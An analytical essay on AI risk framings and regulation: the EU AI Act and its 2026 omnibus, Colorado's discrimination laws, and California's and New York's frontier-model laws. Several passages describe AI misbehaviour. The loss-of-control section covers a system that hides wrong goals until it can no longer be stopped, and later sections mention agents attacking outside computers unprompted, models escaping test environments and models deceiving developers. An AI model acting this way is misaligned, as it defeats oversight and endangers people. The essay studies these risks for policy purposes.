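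He accepts that this balance could break if AI improved AI in a closed loop without people, and he considers such a loop a better target for regulation than thresholds of computing power. Amodei also wants to prevent such a loop, though he seems to think it is closer. Policymakers who treat AI as normal until the loop closes would need to see it coming early enough to pass a law, but AI companies hold much of the evidence.

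### Why sudden loss of control might be different

All three theories start from harms or changes that come with ordinary use. People who regard loss of control as a separate kind of risk doubt that experience with such harms or changes would prepare anyone for loss of control. They begin with the usual argument for catastrophe, in which a system has the wrong goals and a reason to gain resources. According to what philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, even a very capable system could have almost any goal.

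A system in that position also has a reason to behave well for as long as people could stop it, so it would pass its tests and work properly in early use. Once it is strong enough, it would act, and each gain would make the next one easier. More computing power, for example, would let it make better plans for getting still more. Kasirzadeh notes that nothing would slow down a superintelligence the way starvation slows down predators that eat too much of their prey.

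People can't prevent a catastrophe by learning from mistakes if the first serious mistake can't be undone and no earlier one resembled it. A commentary from the think tank CNAS (2025) concludes that policymakers should take precautions now, even though nobody knows whether AI smarter than people is possible or whether people could control it.

Much of the disagreement is about speed. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) divides the belief in imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world soon after. Each claim combines a direction of change with a speed. Someone can accept all three directions and still think institutions will have decades to adapt.

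AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects that hope. It disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control is enough without alignment, and that policymakers can give speculative risks low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, agree that it is hard to find a middle ground between the two positions.

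The case for treating catastrophe as a separate threat is convincing when catastrophe is compared with discrimination, as the hospital algorithm showed, but less so when it is compared with the misbehavior of AI agents. In 2026, agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, which was a small-scale version of some of what the argument predicts, and researchers can learn from them.

Researchers can learn only a limited amount this way, because the systems they catch may be the ones that are bad at hiding. A drop in incidents could mean that developers had solved the problem or that the systems had become better at concealing it. To find out which, researchers would have to look beyond behavior, for example by examining a model's internal workings. Narayanan and Kapoor count the ability to do this as an advantage for defenders, and regard deception as an important engineering problem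 rather than a reason for despair.

### Where the policies overlap

More than one of these accounts could be true. A society with weak institutions and heavily automated infrastructure would probably also be easier for a rogue system to overpower. Many of the policies are compatible too. For example, securing power grids helps against both criminals and AI systems. The accounts conflict most over who should be allowed to have the most capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor favor releasing models openly because it spreads power and helps defenders, but they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligence harder to control.

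| Account | What it predicts | Policies it shares with others |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | Social harms weaken institutions until a shock causes a collapse | Monitoring of AI's effects, with gradual disempowerment and normal technology; central oversight of advanced AI, with sudden loss of control |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | People lose influence as AI replaces them, even if every system works | Monitoring, with accumulative risk and normal technology; redistribution of AI's gains, with normal technology |
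| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | AI spreads slowly and worsens existing social problems, but extinction is unlikely | Monitoring and redistribution, as above; limits on fully automated AI research, with sudden loss of control |
| Sudden loss of control | A capable system with the wrong goals takes over with little warning | Central oversight, with accumulative risk; limits on fully automated AI research, with normal technology |

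## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, accommodates both accounts, with one set of rules for uses of AI and another for the most capable models. The 2021 proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, sorted AI systems by the risks of their uses. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then added a chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law, says the Act regulates AI systems "according to the risks they pose" and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

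### Rules for uses

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine practices that the law bans. One is social scoring, which means rating people by their behavior or character and treating them unjustifiably badly as a result. Others include recognizing emotions in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build face recognition databases. Police may not use face recognition on live footage of public places, with narrow exceptions.

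Many other uses stay legal but carry duties because the Act classes them as high-risk. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Software that sorts CVs falls under employment, and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan falls under essential services. AI that works as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, can be high-risk too.

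Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. A simple program that sorts CVs is high-risk, while a far more capable model that recommends films is not. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines* summarizes the Commission's draft guidelines, under which a company can't avoid the high-risk category by having a person review the results. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

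Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system. The provider must manage the system's risks, examine its data for bias, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it conforms to the law before selling it. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out a shorter list of duties for deployers, the organizations that use the system in their work. Police forces have extra duties. To search recorded footage for a particular suspect, they usually need authorization from a judge or another competent authority, within 48 hours at the latest. They also may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone, a rule that deals directly with wrongful arrests.

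### Rules for models

The rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that develops one and puts it on the EU market, whatever the model is used for. These developers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. Releasing a model openly can exempt a developer from some of the basic duties, but not from those for systemic risk, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

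Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A chip performing a million billion operations a second would take about 317 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would take less than two weeks.

The underlying test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Commission can add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can also change the threshold as technology improves, but had not done so by July 2026. The test leaves open whether capability predicts harm.

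The duties for systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, are to test the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and to protect the model against theft and hacking. A risk counts as systemic if it meets three conditions:

- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
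- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models.

An engineered pandemic would easily fit this definition, and discrimination could too, because the definition mentions fundamental rights. Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, problems of control and models that copy themselves, followed by harmful bias and discrimination. Both framings therefore appear even within the part of the law that concerns models.

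### One model under both sets of rules

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. A software vendor builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants, and a retailer in Spain buys the tool. Once every part of the Act applies, each company will have its own duties:

1. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it, under the article that Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act* reproduces. It then has to test the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents and give companies such as the vendor some technical information. It can do most of this without knowing that anyone will use the model for hiring.
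2. The vendor is the provider of a high-risk system. It must look for risks to applicants' rights, check for bias and put the tool through a conformity assessment. Some minor tools in high-risk areas can get an exemption, but the European Commission rules one out for a job-matching system whose recommendations affect which candidates reach employers.
3. The retailer is the deployer. It must follow the vendor's instructions, put competent people with real authority in charge of oversight, and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's rights, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and stop using it.

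These rules could still fail to prevent a biased ranking. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, points out that the vendor has to manage only risks it can reasonably reduce through its system's design or by providing technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, redesigning the tool probably won't change the model. The vendor may also know little about the data the model's developer used. Most private employers do not have to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, a duty that falls on public authorities and a limited group of companies.

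CDT somewhat underrates what the vendor can do. A vendor could compare models with paired résumés, as Gao and colleagues did, and pick a better one without seeing the training data. But this helps only in high-risk uses, where the vendor has to check. If the same model disadvantages people in a product outside the high-risk list, the Act may not require anyone downstream to check.

### How discrimination left the code's main list

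A code of practice explains how a developer should assess systemic risks, which the Act doesn't do in detail. Independent experts wrote the code with four working groups, and companies, governments and civil society groups commented on the drafts. A developer that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way.

The first draft, in late 2024, named six kinds of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination. The second moved discrimination to a separate list of additional risks. In the third draft, which came out on March 11, 2025, the drafters changed the label of the secondary list from "additional" to "optional", according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. That left four risks that developers always had to assess:

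- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation, such as large-scale deception that changes people's beliefs or behavior

The final code of July 2025 kept these four. It also tells developers to consider whether their models create other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and non-discrimination. But a developer has to fully assess such a risk only if it concludes that the risk meets the legal definition, so it has much more discretion over discrimination than over biological weapons.

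For each risk on the main list, the third draft required the developer to define levels of severity, including one it considered unacceptable, and to have a process for deciding not to release a model. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks the developer had identified. If a developer left out discrimination, it would set no limit on that risk, and the assessors would have no duty to notice the omission.

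Critics had access to the drafters. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), the consumer organization BEUC thanked the chairs for their openness and for holding a workshop with civil society. But many groups rejected the outcome. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group that had taken part in three of the working groups, warned that the requirements were moving "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, also protested that the drafters had made it voluntary to assess the risks of child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images.

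The drafters did not argue that these harms were minor. They acknowledged that the optional risks were serious but thought them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT answered law by law:

| Where the drafters thought the risks belonged | Why CDT thought this was not enough |
|---|---|
| The rest of the AI Act | Most of its protections for rights cover finished systems, and many systems built on a powerful model are not high-risk |
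| The General Data Protection Regulation, on personal data | Authorities decide case by case whether it covers a trained model |
| The Digital Services Act, on online platforms | Its risk assessments bind only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| The Digital Markets Act, on dominant technology firms | It covers only designated firms and requires no assessment of fundamental rights |

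The drafters also relied on the Act's legal definition, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. CDT called this an extra hurdle, since a model has already crossed one threshold before anyone asks about its risks. That objection is weak because the Act itself contains the hurdle. An old, simple program can unfairly reject women's job applications, so it is hard to see hiring bias in general as specific to the most advanced models.

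CDT has two better arguments. First, the preamble names bias and discrimination among the risks that need attention, which would be odd if the definition excluded them. Second, some bias may grow with capability. CDT cites research on African-American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If that pattern is common, a developer can't assume that discrimination is unrelated to its model's advanced capabilities.

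There is also a practical case for a narrow list, though it can't fully explain which risks the drafters made compulsory. A developer can test whether its model helps a novice make a pathogen, and can decide in advance how much help is too much. Defining an unacceptable level of bias is harder for a model that might rank applicants, write advertisements or summarize medical notes, because the harm depends on the use. But the harm from manipulation also depends heavily on who uses a model and for what, and manipulation stayed on the compulsory list.

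### What the digital omnibus postponed

In their answer, the drafters assumed that the rules on high-risk uses would soon protect people from discrimination. In November 2025, before those rules applied, the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators separated the AI amendments from the rest and passed them quickly so that the new deadlines would take effect before the old deadline of August 2, 2026.

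Parliament adopted its position on June 16, the Council approved it on June 29, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on July 27, six days before the deadline. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Effect of the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans, including social scoring | In force since February 2, 2025, and enforceable | No delay |
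| Ban on AI systems that make nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | In force since December 2, 2026 | New |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including systemic risk | In force since August 2, 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026 | No delay |
| Marking of AI-generated content | In force since August 2, 2026; since December 2 for systems already on the market by August | Four extra months for existing systems |
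| High-risk uses, including hiring, credit and policing | Not yet in force; due December 2, 2027 | Delayed by 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Not yet in force; due August 2, 2028 | Delayed by 12 months |

The original Act set a separate transition period for the rules on models. Developers who put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027, to make it comply.

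For some hiring tools, the delay may be permanent. The high-risk rules will not apply to a system that is already on the market when they take effect, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The omnibus confirms that a provider can keep selling copies of such a system. A vendor that launches its tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design could therefore keep supplying private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. How much the exemption matters depends on what counts as a significant change, since companies that build on language models tend to replace the underlying model often.

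Although some amendments weakened protection against everyday harms, the new ban strengthens it. The ban covers two of the harms that the joint letter had complained about, and it applies to systems designed to make such images and to those whose providers fail to take reasonable precautions. This gives the code's drafters some support, because another part of the Act ended up addressing a risk that they had made optional.

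The omnibus also makes it easier to look for discrimination. EU law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, which makes it hard to check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to the developers of other systems and models, but it doesn't require any of them to check for bias.

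The amendments even bring the two sets of rules closer together, because the AI Office will supervise both a general-purpose model and a system built on it when the same corporate group develops both, with some exceptions. A developer that sold its own hiring tool would probably answer to one regulator for both biological weapons risks and biased rankings, while the vendor in the example above would answer to a national authority.

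### Framing, cost or readiness

The omnibus delayed the rules on hiring, credit and policing but left the dates for the rules on systemic risk unchanged. One possible explanation is that lawmakers had come to see catastrophe as the real danger and discrimination as secondary. Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the social effects of automated decisions, describe such a process in general terms. They argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that work on present risks and work on long-term risks could inform each other, but not while some people treat extinction as categorically more important.

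The omnibus is poor evidence that lawmakers simply ranked catastrophe above everything else. They delayed the rules for surgical robots and other regulated products too, where the main danger is physical injury rather than discrimination. They also kept the ban on social scoring and added a ban on an everyday harm, which they would have had little reason to do under that ranking.

Cost better explains the delay, and the official text mentions it openly. The recitals state that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected" and that keeping the old date would raise costs significantly. They attribute these costs to a lack of preparation. The technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply, were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They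 missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one standard, on quality management.

Missing standards can't be the whole explanation, though, because the rules for models had none, and the Commission hadn't requested any by October 2026. It relied on the code of practice instead, although following the code does not give a developer the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would. A code was much easier to produce for a few large developers under one regulator than for all the employers, banks, police forces and software vendors covered by the high-risk rules. The rules for models had also applied for three months when the Commission proposed the omnibus, so postponing them would have meant suspending existing duties.

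The framing probably mattered more when the drafters wrote the code than when lawmakers passed the omnibus. By leaving discrimination to the high-risk rules, the drafters made protection against it depend on standards and national authorities that weren't ready. People who thought discrimination important could have made both decisions. Together, though, the decisions mean that in December 2026 the developer in the example must assess whether its model could help with a biological weapon, while nobody yet has a duty under the high-risk rules to check whether the hiring tool is biased. A rejected applicant can still rely on Europe's older discrimination laws and on data protection law.

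The delay also failed to satisfy critics who think the high-risk rules cost too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly postpone those demands. If the remaining standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same argument about cost before December 2027.

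## American state laws on discrimination and on catastrophe

The European Union put its rules for AI uses and AI models into one law, while American states have tended to pick one kind. Colorado passed a law on discrimination in 2024, and California and New York have since passed laws on catastrophe. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most state AI laws and bills focus on bias, discrimination or deceiving consumers. But by December 2026, California's catastrophe law had been in force for eleven months, while Colorado had replaced its discrimination law, which it never enforced, with a weaker one.

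### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that help decide whether residents get something important, such as a job or an essential government service, and on what terms. Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Legislature Passes New AI Regulation* (2024) gives the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of a protected trait, such as age, race, religion, sex or disability. Because the definition included impact, a tool could discriminate even if nobody intended it to, regardless of how capable it was.

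The developers of these systems and the organizations using them had to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. For an employer, HR Dive reports, that meant running a risk management program, telling people about the AI, and assessing each system's impact every year and within 90 days of any modification. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), people could also correct their data and appeal, and only the attorney general could enforce the law.

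Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on a revision in 2025 and postponed the date to June 30, 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. Alston & Bird (2026) report that Attorney General Phil Weiser then agreed to delay enforcement until the state had finished its rules or amended the act. According to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026), a court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27.

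Polis signed a replacement on May 14. Senate Minority Leader Lisa Frizell, who supported it, told CBS News (2026) that the old law would discourage technology businesses from coming to Colorado and had already driven some away. The replacement removes the duties to avoid and report algorithmic discrimination. It also drops the risk management programs and annual impact assessments, which Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, count among the most burdensome parts of the old act.

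The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Policing is not on the list, so a wrongful arrest after a face match falls outside it. For a hiring tool, it works like this:

1. The developer tells the employer what the tool is for, what kinds of data trained it, what its known limits are and how a person should review its results.
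2. The employer notifies applicants that it uses the tool. A prominent public notice is enough.
3. If the tool materially influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain the tool's role and the applicant's rights.
4. The applicant can correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision and may not simply defer to the tool.

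The new law confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's older discrimination laws, and it divides liability according to each one's share of the fault. A vendor can't use a contract to make the employer pay for discrimination that was the vendor's fault. This gives vendors a financial reason to check for bias, though they no longer have a specific duty to do so.

Enforcement will probably be modest. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that it can fix, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one full-time employee's time.

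The timing also left a gap, because the old act's start date passed on June 30, six months before the new one takes effect. Weiser, who alone can enforce the old act, said he would not do so in the meantime, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. So in December 2026, applicants in Colorado must rely on ordinary discrimination law.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature chose the catastrophic framing in 2024. Its bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). The computing threshold was ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

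Like Colorado's act, California's *SB 1047* imposed a duty of reasonable care. Developers would have had to take care that their models did not cause severe harm, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and to include a way to shut the models down (Fortune, 2024). The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm (California Legislature, *SB 1047*). They would have had 72 hours to report incidents that increased the risk (Inside Global Tech).

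Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system is used in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He said it would apply strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. He also warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest models could give people a false sense of security.

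The first objection is a reason to regulate uses. Under the second, models can be dangerous in themselves, but size and cost don't identify the dangerous ones, so better tests of capability would address it. Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

### What counts as a catastrophe

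Exactly a year after the veto, California enacted SB 53. The law uses the trigger Newsom had criticized, counting a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, wherever anyone deploys it. But it changed the duties, mostly requiring developers to publish and report information and to keep their own promises. It does not impose a general duty of reasonable care or ban the release of dangerous models.

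AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
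- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The threshold is far below extinction, since a single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. But the definition is narrow, because the harm has to come from one incident and by one of these routes. The slow accumulation of damage that Kasirzadeh describes would not qualify, however many people it eventually killed. The definition also excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, and falls in share prices.

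New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and signed amendments on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). She had complained that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

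The table compares the current texts. The New York column draws on New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | The same, for models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York |
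| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Where reports normally go | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
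| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure statement |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

In both states, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous and what it does about the danger. When it releases a model, it must summarize its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information and report incidents, but the main civil penalties apply only to large developers.

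Each developer sets the thresholds in its own framework, so a company that makes few commitments has few it can violate. It still may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, which could narrow developers' discretion.

In 2024, the Colorado and California legislatures each passed a duty of reasonable care, Colorado's covering discrimination and California's covering mass casualties. Neither duty survived, and disclosure requirements mostly replaced both. The weakening of Colorado's law is therefore not by itself evidence that legislators had stopped caring about discrimination, since California's law on catastrophe also lost its strongest provisions. However, California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk and act on what they find, while Colorado no longer requires employers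 to look for discrimination.

### Two incidents under five laws

Suppose an employer in Colorado uses a screening tool that rejects thousands of applicants because of their race. Suppose also that a large developer's frontier model gives someone expert help, unavailable elsewhere, in making a chemical weapon that kills 60 people in a single attack. The table shows what each law would require if it were in force and the state had jurisdiction over the employer or developer.

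| Law | Thousands of applicants rejected | 60 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act | Before: reasonable care, a risk management program, yearly impact assessments and notices. After: a report of the discrimination, correction of data and an appeal | Does not apply |
| Colorado, 2026 act | Before: documentation from the developer and a notice to applicants. After: an explanation within 30 days, correction of data and human review | Does not apply |
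| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Does not apply | Before: reasonable care, a means of shutdown and no release at unreasonable risk. After: a report within 72 hours |
| California, SB 53 | Does not apply | Before: a published framework, followed in practice, and summaries of risk assessments. After: a report within 15 days, or 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Does not apply | Before: as in SB 53, plus a disclosure statement and a fee. After: a report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger |

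None of the laws applies to both incidents. The California and New York laws don't cover unfair rejections of applicants, however many there are, because discrimination isn't one of the three routes to a catastrophe. Colorado's laws cover decisions about a particular person's access to something such as a job, so they don't cover the victims of a chemical attack.

Colorado's change of approach can make discrimination harder to detect, because discrimination usually shows up as a pattern across many applicants. A Black applicant who receives an accurate explanation of her own rejection still can't see that the tool rejected Black applicants at a higher rate. An impact assessment might have revealed this to the employer before most of the rejections. Under the new law, someone has to collect many applicants' cases or obtain the employer's records to show the pattern. If thousands of people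 ask for human review, the employer could also argue that reviewing every case isn't commercially reasonable.

The laws on catastrophe also have limited effect after the event. If the developer had published an honest framework, followed it and reported the attack on time, it would owe no penalty under SB 53, even though 60 people had died. SB 53 penalizes developers for failing to disclose, lying, or breaking their own rules. Victims' families could still sue under other laws, just as rejected applicants can, but SB 53 gives the families no new claim for the deaths.

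If a hospital in Colorado used an algorithm that underestimated how sick some patients were, and 60 of them died over two years, the deaths could fall outside the laws on both catastrophe and discrimination. SB 53 would not apply, because the deaths did not involve a weapon, a crime or an escape from control, and did not result from a single incident. Colorado's new law exempts organizations covered by the federal health privacy law, which include most hospitals, from its main duties except in employment decisions. The hospital would owe patients little more than a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. Older discrimination laws would apply if the algorithm discriminated, but if it was merely inaccurate, the families would have to rely on ordinary medical negligence law.

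### Regulating models or regulating uses

Newsom's complaint about deployment makes good sense for the screening tool, because whether a ranking program harms anyone depends on what it ranks, whom it ranks and whether anyone checks the results. The employer knows these things, but the developer of the underlying model may not. A rule on uses also avoids regulating the same model when someone uses it to suggest recipes.

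It makes less sense for the chemical weapon. The attacker may have used an ordinary chatbot at home, which is not a high-risk setting, and would be unlikely to obey a requirement to file an impact assessment. The same model may suggest recipes to one person and answer chemistry questions for the next, so the developer is the only law-abiding party who can prevent the harm at that point. Some harms could also occur before anyone deploys a model. The models that broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 had no customers to regulate. SB 53 can cover such cases because its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and storing models, and it requires large developers to manage the risks of internal use.

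Rules on models have their own weakness because they need a way to identify the dangerous ones. Computing power is easy to measure in advance, but it is only a proxy for danger. A small model trained on biological data might be more dangerous than a large one trained on novels. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require more legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions.

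A list of uses can be just as incomplete. Colorado's new law leaves out policing and exempts advertising, content moderation and fraud prevention. It also exempts the provider of a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets or configures the chatbot for important decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using it for them. An employer that pastes résumés into such a chatbot anyway would presumably be solely responsible.

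### What past incidents can show

The best evidence for regulating uses comes from records of harm that has already happened. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used the AI Incident Database, which had collected more than 1,200 incidents since 2020. Hoffmann drew on a detailed analysis of over 200 of them to identify six ways in which AI leads to harm:

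- Harm by design, as when a developer builds an app for making fake nude pictures of real people.
- Misuse of a system against its developer's intentions.
- Attacks on AI systems.
- AI failures, including errors and bias.
- Failures of human oversight, such as a driver who stops paying attention because the car mostly steers itself.
- Integration harm, in which a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where someone put it.

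She then classified a random sample of 200 incidents to check that the categories still fit newer cases. AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200, more than any other mechanism, and most incidents were unintentional.

Integration harm is the hardest kind to prevent by testing a model. For example, Chicago's police adopted a system that listens for gunfire. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before, and officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911. Starbucks used software that scheduled workers according to predicted demand, which left them with unstable hours and incomes. Neither system needed to be very capable to cause these problems. Colorado's law on uses might not prevent them either, because it doesn't cover policing and it exempts routine scheduling unless the schedule materially affects something such as pay.

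Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities" so far. She considers a system's context and governance better predictors, and criticizes policies that use computing power as a proxy for danger. The examples strongly support one part of her argument, that simple systems can do serious harm. A law that covers only frontier models will therefore miss much of that harm.

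They are weaker evidence about the correlation itself. Hoffmann argues from many cases that involved single-purpose systems, without measuring how capable each system was. Outsiders generally can't tell which model was involved. Simple systems have also been in use for longer and in more places, so they could cause most incidents even if each use of a frontier model were more dangerous. A better test would compare harm per use, weighted by severity, but nobody records how often people use each system. Hoffmann acknowledges that the database depends on journalists, who prefer striking stories, and that it misses harms that don't occur as separate incidents.

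A more basic objection is that a list of past incidents provides little evidence about events that haven't happened yet. If the chance of an AI catastrophe had been 45% a year, five years would still pass without one about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Five years without a catastrophe therefore rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, only an annual chance above 45%. This calculation also assumes that the chance stays constant, although models have become much more capable. Under Price's principle, worse outcomes require more certainty before anyone dismisses them, and such a record provides far less certainty than dismissing a catastrophe would require.

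However, the objection doesn't show that catastrophe is likely or that 10^26 operations is the right threshold for concern. SB 53's findings say only that "there is concern" that advanced systems could have dangerous capabilities. Supporters of rules on models need a different kind of evidence, such as near misses or tests of whether a model can help with a weapon. The incidents of summer 2026 are evidence of this kind. They came from capable models and happened too late for the 2025 study to cover.

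Hoffmann recommends mandatory incident reporting, which would give both sides better data. The laws in California and New York require only a little of it. Developers have to report incidents such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers, so the company would probably have had to report the attack only if the agents' deception met that test. Developers never have to include biased hiring tools in these reports. California's first annual summary, due by January 1, 2027, will give the public anonymized totals rather than individual cases.

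### Federal efforts to override the states

Republicans in Washington first tried to stop both kinds of law by proposing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Polis supported the moratorium, and 40 attorneys general, including Colorado's, opposed it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. President Trump later issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation. Hochul signed New York's act soon afterwards anyway, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

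In court, the federal government concentrated on discrimination. According to CFO Dive, xAI argued in a lawsuit that Colorado's 2024 act violated the First Amendment and that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. The Justice Department moved to join the lawsuit, challenging the act under the Equal Protection Clause. The replacement law omits both the bias audits and a provision on diversity, equity and inclusion that the department had challenged (Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026)).

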